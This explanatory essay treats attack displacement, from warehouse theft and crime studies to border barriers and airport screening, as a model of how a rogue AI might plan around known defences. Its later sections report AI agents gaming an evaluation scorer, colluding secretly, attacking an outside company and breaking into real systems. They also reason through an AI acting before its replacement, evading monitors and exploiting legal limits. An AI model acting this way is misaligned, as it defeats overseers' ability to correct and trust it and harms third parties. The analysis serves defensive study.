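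The benefit to other car owners also depends on thieves not knowing which cars have LoJack. In Mexico, Ford fitted LoJack to new cars of particular models in some states but not others, and thieves could find out which models and states were covered. They stole fewer of the protected cars but more cars of the same models in states where LoJack did not operate.

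## Where attacks go when a route is blocked

An attacker who finds one route blocked can give up or switch to another target, place, time or method. This switch is called displacement. If nobody attacks a defence, it may have prevented an attack or only displaced it, and the owner cannot tell which by looking at the defence alone.

### Valuing a lock that nobody tries

Suppose a thief can get into a warehouse through the gate, a window or the roof, with chances of success of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The thief has studied the building and takes the best way in, so the owner's risk is 0.6. The residual value of a defence is its remaining benefit to its owner when the attacker avoids it. Here, that is how much the defence lowers the thief's best chance of success.

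| What the owner does | Thief's best chance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | – |
| Closes the gate | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Closes the window | 0.6 | 0 |
| Closes the gate and the window | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Locks the goods in a cage that halves every chance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adds the cage and closes the gate | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Locking the gate lowers the risk by only 0.1, because the thief uses the window instead. Locking the window as well lowers it by a further 0.3. But locking the window alone achieves nothing, since the thief was going to use the gate anyway. An owner who judged each lock separately would think the window lock useless and the gate lock nearly useless, although together they remove two thirds of the risk.

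The cage may not stop the thief, but the thief has to get past it on every route. It lowers the risk from 0.6 to 0.3, three times the reduction from a perfect lock on the gate. A weak barrier that attackers must cross can therefore reduce risk more than a strong one they can bypass.

### Cost, delay and detection

Attackers also consider what an attack will cost. Suppose the goods are worth $10,000 to the thief, and preparing the break-in costs $2,000 for the gate, $4,000 for the window and $3,000 for the roof. On average the thief gains $4,000 by the gate (0.6 × $10,000 − $2,000) and $1,000 by the window, but loses $1,000 by the roof. If the owner closes the gate and the window, only the losing route remains, so the thief stays away and the risk falls to zero instead of 0.2. Even when an attack goes ahead, the resources it uses up can matter, which is the argument for missile silos that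 absorb warheads.

Delay is worth more if somebody is looking for the attacker. Suppose that preparing to use the window takes ten extra nights, and that a patrol has a 5 percent chance of catching the thief on each of them. The thief avoids being caught on all ten nights about 60 percent of the time, so the chance of success by the window falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Closing the gate now lowers the risk by 0.3 instead of 0.1. Without the patrol, the ten-night delay would not reduce the risk any further.

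A defence that attackers avoid can leave the owner worse off, but only if the attacker and the owner rank the routes differently. A well-informed attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible has already chosen the most damaging route, so closing it cannot increase the damage. But the thief only wants the goods. Suppose a theft through the gate costs the owner $10,000, while one through the window costs $20,000 because the thief wrecks machinery on the way in. Closing the gate then raises the owner's expected loss from $6,000 to $10,000.

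### Does crime move round the corner?

Critics of local crime prevention have long argued that it only moves crime elsewhere, an effect called displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to make crime harder or less rewarding in particular situations. The review looked for displacement and its opposite, "diffusion of benefits", in which crime falls among places or targets that nobody has protected. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results.

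| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time of day or week | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime moved elsewhere. On average, the projects prevented more crime than they displaced.

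These results are encouraging, but the totals are even only because diffusion was more common than displacement for changes of place, which made up nearly half of the examinations. Displacement was more common in every other row. Researchers looked least often at changes of method and time, which a careful attacker might well prefer. They can also miss displacement if offenders move to another police district or take up a crime that victims seldom report.

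Most of the evaluations looked at displacement only as a side issue. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, designed specifically to find it. The researchers chose one small area known for prostitution and another known for drugs and violence, and drew two rings of streets around each. They dropped a third area, known for burglary, because the police did not carry out the plan there consistently. In the other two, the police made many arrests and worked with other agencies to remove opportunities for crime, under strict instructions not to give the surrounding streets any extra attention.

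Trained observers watched single blocks for twenty minutes at a time, more than 6,000 times in all. In the first month, visible prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70 percent and visible drug activity by 55 percent. Neither increased in the surrounding streets. Prostitution there fell by between 38 and 64 percent after adjustment for citywide trends, depending on the ring and the period. Drug activity there also fell, but it had been so low that chance could explain the change.

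The team also interviewed people the police had arrested. Only about one in ten of the prostitutes and drug offenders said they had moved. Most lived nearby and felt safer among people they knew, and drug dealers expected violence if they tried to sell on someone else's street. Some of the women stayed in the area but began arranging meetings with clients in advance, so the observers no longer saw them on the street.

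Two small areas in one city are weak evidence for general conclusions. The police also took many offenders off the streets, and prosecutors fast-tracked the cases of 21 repeat violent offenders. Crime in nearby streets may have fallen partly because some offenders were in jail and could not move there. The interviews are therefore better evidence of offenders' reluctance to move than the counts are.

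Offenders also did not know where the operation ended or how long it would last. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, give two reasons why protection spreads: offenders are uncertain in this way, and they overestimate how far the rewards of a crime have fallen. LoJack, a hidden car tracker, also protects cars without one, because thieves cannot tell which cars have it.

### Car thieves and bombers at the same barrier

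In June 2002 Israel began building a barrier between itself and the West Bank to keep out suicide bombers. Israel started in the north, where most of the bombers had come from, and did not build the southern part until after 2005. The barrier also hindered car thieves, who took about 80 percent of the cars stolen in Israel to West Bank workshops that broke them up for parts.

*Border Walls and Smuggling Spillovers* (Getmansky, Grossman and Wright, 2019) treats the barrier's construction as a natural experiment, because the order in which sections were built had nothing to do with car theft. It compares monthly thefts in Israeli towns behind the new barrier, towns facing the open stretch, and towns too far away to be affected by either.

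| Towns | Thefts per 1,000 residents a month, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the northern barrier | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| Facing the unbuilt southern stretch | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Far from both | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Relative to the distant towns, theft fell by 41 percent in the north, behind the barrier, and rose by 34 percent in the south, where there was none. The average for all towns fell only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.67. Comparing only the north with the south would have exaggerated the barrier's effect in the north by about 60 percent, because thefts in the south were rising.

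Theft also fell more where the barrier forced longer detours. Before the barrier, thieves could use dirt tracks, but afterwards they had to drive through checkpoints. Each kilometre this added to the trip was associated with about 6 percent fewer thefts. Theft fell by 32 percent in towns where the best route had always passed through a checkpoint, and by 83 percent where the detour was longest, adding 54 percent to the journey.

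Arrest records and burglary figures suggest that the northern gangs did not move south. The gangs already in the south stole more cars, and the northern gangs probably turned to other crimes, including burglary. Attacks can therefore shift to another place even if the attackers do not move, as long as somebody still wants the stolen parts.

The same barrier had a very different effect on bombers. Perry, Apel and colleagues (2017) studied attacks from 1999 to 2011 in *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* and concluded that the barrier and the security work around it reduced suicide bombings and deaths with little or no displacement. In some places, attackers turned to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning.

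The difference probably depends on whom the soldiers were looking for. At the checkpoints they mainly watched people entering Israel and paid less attention to cars with Israeli plates leaving. Bombers from the northern West Bank had to travel many kilometres to reach an unfinished stretch, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, and the barrier helped the security forces stop them before they attacked. But Israel was also pursuing the leaders and bomb-makers of the armed groups during those years, so the barrier was not the only reason attacks were prevented.

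Between 2006 and 2010 the United States built another 548 miles of wall along its border with Mexico. *Border Walls*, a study using records of 5.7 million mostly unauthorised Mexican migrants, found that some people responded by changing their route or destination and others by staying at home. It estimates that the new wall reduced migration by a net 300,000 people, about a third of the decline between 2005 and 2015.

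### Metal detectors and other hostages

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) uses a database of international terrorist attacks to show that hijackings fell sharply and stayed low for the next three years, while kidnappings and other hostage-taking on the ground rose. Hostages on the ground could bring much the same ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity as hijacked passengers.

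*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the pattern of attacks shifted when a new policy began. Its statistical model relates the number of each kind of attack to the earlier numbers of every kind. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, sieges and assassinations rose. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* reports that Enders found roughly one additional attack of another type for every hijacking prevented.

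A review of five studies of airport security reached a similar result. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site reports averages of about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period, with no statistically significant change in the total. However, four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so their results are not independent.

Some of the replacement attacks were deadlier. Kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. When the United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985, attackers turned to diplomats outside the grounds. According to the NSF, the American science-funding agency, Sandler concluded that this shift from buildings to people may have meant fewer incidents but led to more deaths. The terrorists wanted concessions and publicity and did not choose their methods by the number of deaths, so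 blocking one method could push them to a deadlier one. These defences may therefore have had negative residual value.

Airport screening can still be worth having even if the attacks it displaces become somewhat deadlier on average, because it is also a defence against rare but far worse attacks. Hijackers in the 1970s usually wanted money, the release of prisoners or asylum, whereas the four hijackings of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. But screening also needs updating. By the end of the 1970s some hijackers were getting past the detectors with plastic guns, and at the start of the 1980s others threatened passengers with bottles of what they said was inflammable liquid.

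Terrorists do not always switch targets when security tightens. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, expected that tighter security inside the United States after 2001 might push attacks onto American targets abroad. Between 1994 and 2013, attacks fell in both places. They explain that most groups hostile to the United States were fighting local wars, and few could operate far from home. The United States was also attacking some of these groups directly, so it is hard to say how much the security measures contributed to the decline.

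### Who moves and who gives up

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three things that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with other places or methods, and suitable targets nearby. Career criminals and people who steal for money or to pay for drugs are the most likely to look for another opportunity. Casual offenders often stop. A casual shoplifter, for example, will not cross town to steal if the local supermarket tightens its security. People who act out of anger also often stop once the situation has changed.

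Most of the reasons that keep ordinary offenders in place do not apply to determined planners, who can study unfamiliar targets and learn new methods, and who have no territory to defend. They can also find out where a protective measure ends, which removes the uncertainty that causes much of the diffusion of benefits. The hostage-takers of the 1970s and the car gangs are therefore a better guide to how such planners behave than the offenders in Jersey City.

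A motivated attacker still needs the means to attack in another way, which the groups that could not reach Americans abroad lacked. An attacker with a single skill, or time for only one attempt, may have no good second choice. But a defender who doesn't know how many choices an attacker has should assume, as in the warehouse example, that the attacker will take the best route still open. The low displacement rates in the crime studies are a poor reason to expect that attacker to give up.

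### Someone has to be waiting

Armies deliberately use displacement to steer attackers towards a place the defenders have chosen. In an example from *Obstacle-Integration Principles*, one company of tanks and infantry covers the obstacles and turns an enemy battalion south, into the main defending force's field of fire. As a rule of thumb, if the commander expects an enemy company at the point where the turn begins, at least a platoon has to be able to fire on that point.

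How an obstacle should look depends on where the defenders want the enemy to go. According to *Combined Arms Obstacle Integration*, an obstacle meant to close a road should be easy to see, so that the enemy chooses another road. One meant to trap the enemy under fire should be less visible, or the enemy may never enter the trap. To slow attackers inside the trap, engineers scatter obstacles that look easy to cross or go round. The attackers then have to stop at one after another while the defenders shoot.

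The warehouse example shows why the obstacle and the waiting force work much better together than alone. Suppose the owner hides a guard behind the window, which cuts the thief's chance of success there from 0.5 to 0.1. If the gate is open, the thief uses it, so the guard makes no difference. Closing the gate without posting the guard lowers the thief's chance by only 0.1. With both measures, a thief who doesn't know about the guard tries the window and has a 0.1 chance of success, while one who knows tries the roof and has a 0.2 chance.

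Defenders who block one route have to know which route the attackers will take next and have a strong enough force there in time. France failed to do this when the Germans went past the Maginot Line. Civilian defenders often have no force on the new route. Airport guards could do nothing about a kidnapping across town, and the police would have had to protect a vast number of possible victims to prevent one.

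The people guarding the remaining route must also be willing to stop the attack. Kim and Tajima argue in *Smuggling and Border Enforcement* that fences and patrols can reduce smuggling only if officials at the legal crossings are not working with the smugglers. If they are, a stronger fence merely shifts more of the traffic to those crossings.

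## Would a rogue AI plan around known defences?

A thief who has studied a warehouse can ignore the locked gate and climb through a window. A rogue AI might treat humanity's defences in much the same way, as a map of what to avoid. The argument that it would do so has four premises:

1. The AI wants an outcome, such as freedom from human control, and does not mind how it gets there.
2. It can find out which routes to that outcome people have defended, and roughly how well.
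3. It compares the routes it knows and picks the one most likely to succeed.
4. It acts only when that route looks good enough.

If all four are true, defences affect which route the AI takes but don't necessarily lower its chance of success. As with the thief, that chance falls only if the next-best route is clearly worse.

But an AI that acts only when it expects good odds can also be deterred. Suppose it will attack only if it expects to succeed more than half the time, and its best route works 60 percent of the time. Defences that cut this to 45 percent prevent the attack altogether, even though they would stop only 55 percent of attempts if the AI did attack.

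### When one victory is enough

The "single domain theorem", from Otto and SammyDMartin's *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, is the strongest reason to think that a good route will usually remain. A domain is a field of ability, such as hacking, manipulating people or inventing new technology. If an attacker can beat the defenders in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the attacker wins overall, however strong the defence is elsewhere.

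This is true almost by definition, because a "sufficient" domain is one where a single victory is enough. The harder question is whether any such domain exists. Suppose there are five domains and the AI has an even chance in each, independently of the others. If one victory is enough and the AI can try all five, it succeeds 97 percent of the time. If it has to win in all five, it succeeds 3 percent of the time. Otto and SammyDMartin say they do not know how strong an AI would need to be in a single domain, though they think an extremely deadly biological weapon might be enough. They rate biology as strongly favouring the attacker and computer security as moderately favouring the attacker, but call these ratings speculative.

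An AI that only wanted to cause a catastrophe might need to win in just one domain. One that wanted to stay in power afterwards would also need electricity, spare parts, and people or robots to do physical work, which makes it more likely that defenders could stop it at some point.

Otto and SammyDMartin also point to a legal asymmetry. A defensive AI that follows its owners' wishes has to obey the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. A rogue AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, steal money and pay people to work for it. The defender's legal powers depend on who runs it:

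| Who runs the defensive AI | Main limit on what it can do |
|---|---|
| Private security company | Few powers outside its clients' own systems |
| Police | Can act only after a crime, and only on the state's territory |
| Army | Normally can't act against the state's own citizens; action abroad may start a war |
| Secret service | Can work outside the usual rules, but discovery may cause a conflict |
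| Government itself | Bound by the constitution |

Laws are public, so an AI could read in advance when each of these defenders may intervene. It might stay within the law for as long as possible, or work from a country where nobody has the power to stop it, much as an army attacks along the boundary between two defending units. If it could take over by persuasion alone, without committing a crime, the law might never allow an AI police force to act.

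But the law also helps the defenders. They can openly use money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, while the rogue AI has to hide. If the AI's owner wants it stopped, the defenders already have permission. The legal limits on defenders matter most when the owner doesn't believe the AI is dangerous, or wants it to take over.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Byrnes argues that in many scenarios even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect people from bad ones, because attackers may have the advantage, the good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. He doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient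 society would solve this. The remaining options he sees are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct or switch off. He thinks people are unlikely to carry them out.

His argument is a good reason not to rely on hardening alone, but it does not make hardening useless. The argument concerns AIs powerful enough to threaten the world, and a barrier that would barely slow such an AI could still stop a weaker one.

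### How an AI differs from a general staff

The German planners of 1940 had a few months and a limited number of officers to compare routes into France. An AI could run thousands of copies of itself, each studying a different way past a defence, and pool the results. This helps most with work the AI can do privately, such as reading documents and running simulations. It helps less with testing a real defence, because a single clumsy test may alert the defenders, and more copies can make more mistakes.

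An AI might also be more patient. Louis XIV's fortresses bought him time partly because British politicians tired of the war, but an AI has no voters or campaigning season. It does need computers, though, and the people who run them may switch it off or replace it with a newer model long before it finishes a slow plan.

The largest difference may be that an AI could influence which defences people build. The Germans could exploit the gaps in the Maginot Line, but they had no say in where the French built it. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest asking advanced AI for the best ways to defend against AI. If the adviser is the future attacker, it can give excellent advice about every route of attack except the one it intends to use. People can check whether a proposed defence would work, but they will find it much harder to notice that one is missing. Asking several AI models would help, unless they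 are copies of one another or share the same goal.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

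Many of the agents had received exercises that were impossible because of design mistakes. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the exercises. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got those answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

One agent compared several ways of getting past the check, considering whether each would make an answer look honest and also hide the earlier cheating. It then assigned parts of the work to other agents, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group.

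Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder behaviour by the company's Claude models. Some bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or limits on their own tools. Others submitted a sensitive form through a real website when they should not have, or exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

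Both accounts support the premise that an AI may care more about the outcome than the method. The OpenAI agents also compared routes around a check they thought they knew about, which is close to planning around a known defence. But the accounts are weak evidence that an AI would plan a takeover over months or years. The agents were trying to pass hacking exercises that people had given them, and such exercises reward persistence and getting past barriers. They dealt with obstacles as they met them, over hours or days. A long-range planner would sometimes have to behave well for months and pass up easy gains to avoid suspicion.

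Whom the agents tried to deceive also matters. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the inquiry he worked on for METR, Greenblatt (2026) says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tried to alter the records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the scorer. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they may have missed something.

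Anthropic drew a similar distinction in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It did not believe that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals of its own, but it had seen the model misbehave to complete difficult tasks. This is not very reassuring, since the skills that let agents cooperate to fool a scorer would also be useful for a larger aim. The incidents are much stronger evidence of what such agents can do than of what they would want without an assigned task.

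### Mistakes in the map

The OpenAI agents planned around a defence that did not exist. They had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would examine their methods, but OpenAI had not set up that check. They could have submitted their answers within hours and passed. Instead they spent days on projects they did not need and drew attention to themselves by attacking another company.

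The imaginary check therefore delayed and exposed the agents, as a good fixed defence might. It also did harm, because the agents attacked Hugging Face when they had no need to. A defender who bluffs about a barrier may likewise divert attackers to another target.

A barrier described as closed may also be open. In four incidents that Anthropic examined in September, Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. An attacker who trusted those instructions would have overlooked the easiest way out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

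These models also misread what they found. One tested at length whether its internet connection was real and decided that it was in a complete replica of the internet. Another attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Anthropic thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. An AI with that habit would judge its own chances poorly, so it might attack a strong defence that a clear-headed planner would avoid.

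Public documents therefore give an AI an incomplete and sometimes false account of the defences. They still help by narrowing down what it needs to find out. To correct the mistakes, it has to ask people, steal information or test the defences, and all three carry some risk of discovery.

### Would anyone notice the preparations?

Otto and SammyDMartin illustrate that risk with LogiCore-7, an invented AI that manages a company's supply network. It passes every safety test and then starts hiding copies of its core programs in connected systems. Each step looks like routine maintenance. But security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitoring system shows the AI using far more computing power than its job requires. People combine the two warnings, cut the AI off from the network and shut it down.

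The story shows how preparation can give an attacker away, but it assumes that the alarms work and that somebody acts on them. The 2026 incidents were less encouraging. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about its agents' break-in until about a week afterwards. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so OpenAI had plenty of earlier activity to notice.

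Anthropic found one of its four incidents only in August, although it had happened in January. The company later tested its newer monitors on the three main cases. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst case because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that stops a model if it aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. These results are encouraging, but a past incident that a monitor's designers have studied is easier to catch than a new one.

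How quickly people notice failures matters most for plans with many steps. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, and each attempt at a step works 95 percent of the time. If any failure ends the plan, the whole plan works only 36 percent of the time. If people notice half of the failures, and the AI can retry a step after the rest, the figure rises to 59 percent. If people never notice, the AI can keep trying until every step works. Extra steps therefore protect people only to the extent that someone is watching for failures. In practice, though, a failed step can't always be retried, and several failures may share a cause that retrying won't fix.

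### Waiting or acting early

Otto and SammyDMartin cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who pointed out that an AI facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success, instead of waiting for better odds. They add that an AI might attack early because it is overconfident or wants less than control of the world.

A defence on a rogue AI's best route can change whether the AI attacks now or prepares first, even if it never tests the defence. Suppose an attack now has a 10 percent chance of success. With twelve months of preparation, the AI could use its best route, which has a 40 percent chance. If people defend that route, an equally good detour takes eighteen months to prepare. Each month there is an 8 percent chance that people replace the AI. Allowing for that risk, preparing gives the AI about a 15 percent chance of success if its best route is undefended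 and about 9 percent if it needs the detour, so the defence makes attacking now the better option.

| AI's choice | Chance of still running | Chance of success if still running | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Best route after 12 months | 37% | 40% | 15% |
| Detour after 18 months | 22% | 40% | 9% |

The AI does better by waiting if its best route is open, but by attacking at once if people have defended that route. The defence lowers its chance of success from 15 percent to 10. Unlike the thief in the warehouse, an AI facing replacement is worse off if it delays, even if nobody is looking for it.

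The drawback is that the attack comes sooner, when defenders may be less ready, and an attack that fails to take control can still kill many people. The AI also has to know about the defence early enough to change its plan.

The models in the 2026 incidents did not seem to wait for good odds. Anthropic describes them as reckless, willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. They are closer to the AI that attacks early with bad information than to the patient planner in the map argument. Defences can work well against such an attacker because it may run into them. Later models may be less impulsive, which would make one with hostile goals harder to catch.

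Replacing a model also protects people only if the new model does not share the old one's goals. If the old model helps to train or test its successor, it may be able to pass its goals on. It could then take the eighteen-month detour, because its successor would finish the plan.

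## Fixed defences meant to hold even when the attacker knows them

Some defences work even when the attacker knows about them, because every route meets the same obstacle. A minefield that closes only one road is different, since a planner who knows where it is can take another. The cage in the warehouse example blocked every route, so knowing about it did not help the thief. Kerckhoffs similarly wanted ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knew how they worked.

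A fixed defence can hold against an attacker who knows it only if it relies on a real limit on what the attacker can do, and the attacker cannot reach the goal without overcoming that limit. Most disputes about whether such a defence could stop a rogue AI are about whether it meets one of these conditions.

### What no intelligence can do

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for limits that would bind even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They reject the idea that it would be nearly omnipotent. Some problems need more steps than any computer could finish, nobody can extract information from a message that does not contain it, and acting on the physical world takes time, energy and equipment, however clever the actor. The researchers hypothesise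 that people can build reliable safeguards from these limits, but they do not promise a perfect defence.

In the main example, Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. At first AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. As they assume AIvan is more and more capable, they add metal shielding that blocks radio signals, and then ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they allow that AIvan may have invented new physics, and fall back on a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers that only the two of them have.

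A small example shows why the pad is so strong. Alice numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. To send YES with the pad numbers 3, 17 and 9, she moves each letter forward by the matching number of places, starting again at A after Z, and gets BVB. If the pad had read 5, 21 and 10, BVB would have meant WAR. Every three-letter word has a pad that turns it into BVB, and all pads are equally likely. AIvan therefore learns only the length of the message, however much intelligence or computing power he has.

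But the pad protects the message only while it travels to Bob. The pad has to be as long as everything Alice will ever send, she can use each number only once, and somebody has to carry a copy to Bob. AIvan can still try to photograph the pad, plant a camera over Alice's desk or bribe Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept this, and want each layer to force AIvan to use more time, computing power or energy and to give people more chances to notice AIvan.

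### Talking a way past the guards

The obvious way for an AI to get round these defences is to persuade somebody to hand over the secret. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion may fail, and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a key into pieces so that nobody can use it alone.

Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading any one employee to help it open a vault. If any of five employees can open the vault alone, and the AI can try them all, it succeeds 67 percent of the time. If all five have to agree, it succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, and nearly every attempt leaves someone who refused and can report it. As with any layered defence, a single trick that works on everybody, such as a forged order from their director, would raise the AI's chance back to 20 percent.

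Human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet program damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control computers had no internet connection, apparently because someone carried it in on a USB stick. An engineer can still walk out of a shielded room with the secret. In role-playing experiments well over a decade ago, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and often persuaded the person guarding it to let him out. Only one guard had to agree in those experiments, so they are better evidence against trusting a single person than against the five-person vault.

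A more serious difficulty is the number of vaults. Power stations, waterworks, laboratories and weapons depots would all need such rules, and people who keep following them through years without an attack. Setting this up is slow, while AI is advancing quickly. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a page on its wider research programme, makes the related point that people have to develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. An AI might also discover a weapon that nobody has thought of, much as physicists discovered the atomic bomb, and secure passwords would not protect against it.

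Stronger fixed defences would make the world safer from any dangerous AI, whoever built it. Training one company's AI to behave well doesn't stop a criminal from using a different one, but a well-guarded waterworks is harder for either AI to poison.

### Armour for the sheep

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for hardening on a much larger scale. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which a superintelligence called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the AI extraordinary new technology while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

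Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every attacker requires constant surveillance by some central power, and a capable AI could take over the surveillance system and use it against people. An air filter in a school is much less useful to an attacker.

Buterin's main example is airborne disease. Epidemiologists use R0 for the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if the number of people each case infects falls below 1. Buterin expects filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light to cut that number fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected would cut it another threefold, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system in the airways a further 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut, and he gives the range as 10 to 20.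 The table applies his figures to a disease as contagious as measles, with an R0 of about 15.

| Defences in place | People infected by each case |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Cleaner air | 3.8 |
| Cleaner air and immediate testing | 1.3 |
| Cleaner air, immediate testing and stronger immunity | 0.8 |

Buterin says the combination would stop even measles from spreading. By this arithmetic it barely would, and only near the top of his range, since a tenfold cut would leave each case infecting 1.5 people. An equally contagious germ that the tests cannot detect would also spread, at 2.5 people per case. If half of all infections happen at home, perfect air in every public building can only halve the spread. Less contagious diseases are far easier to stop. Early Covid had an R0 of around 3, so cleaner air alone would have brought it below 1 if the cleaner air had reached everywhere people infect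 each other.

Of these measures, cleaner air comes closest to a defence that works against any airborne germ, because a filter catches particles whatever is inside them. Testing depends more on which germs the designers expected, so Buterin also wants environmental sensors that read unfamiliar genetic sequences. He concedes that his arguments do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", artificial organisms whose molecules are reversed. But he thinks those weapons could not give an AI a sudden, clean victory either.

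He also admits to being more optimistic about software than most security experts. If everybody has an AI that finds flaws, developers can run it before they release a program and leave the attacker little to find. He expects bugs to remain in unimportant software, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

Buterin names three preconditions for all this:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
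2. The leading AI cannot hack everybody else's defences and disable them at once.
3. It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

For the third, he suggests giving people, or at least politicians and officials, an AI of their own that helps them to spot manipulation.

He argues that the defences don't have to stop an attack completely, because an AI that already holds a powerful position would be deterred if its attack would probably fail in part. That is plausible for an AI with a lot to lose, but less so for one facing replacement within months.

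### Who would make the armour?

In his replies under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he thinks that by then the best AIs would all be hostile, and that governments and companies would trust them. Those AIs would be developing the air filters and vaccines, and could put money into many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

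Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that the company ask its AI for the fifty best defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a good idea that the AI had missed, the company would have grounds to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo answered that outside experts would already recommend many reforms that OpenAI has not made, and that this has not convinced people it is malicious. Experts always disagree about priorities, so a project missing from the AI's list would be only weak evidence of malice.

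Kokotajlo also fears that friendly AIs would be too far behind hostile ones. He thinks a six-month lead would probably let the hostile AIs win, and he would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another. Davidson replied that six months matters less than it seems because building physical things takes years. Kokotajlo discusses armour in general by analogy with murder, which societies fight mainly by catching murderers because nobody could put everyone in body armour.

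His objection is much stronger against some of Buterin's proposals than others. Anyone with a meter can check the output of an ultraviolet lamp, and a lamp installed in 2027 would still work in 2030 even if friendly AIs had fallen behind. But Buterin also imagines a wearable device that prints medicines and injects them automatically, and a hostile AI that controlled it could kill the wearer. Defences are safest when their users can test them and nobody can change them remotely, which favours simple fixed defences over clever ones that need constant updates.

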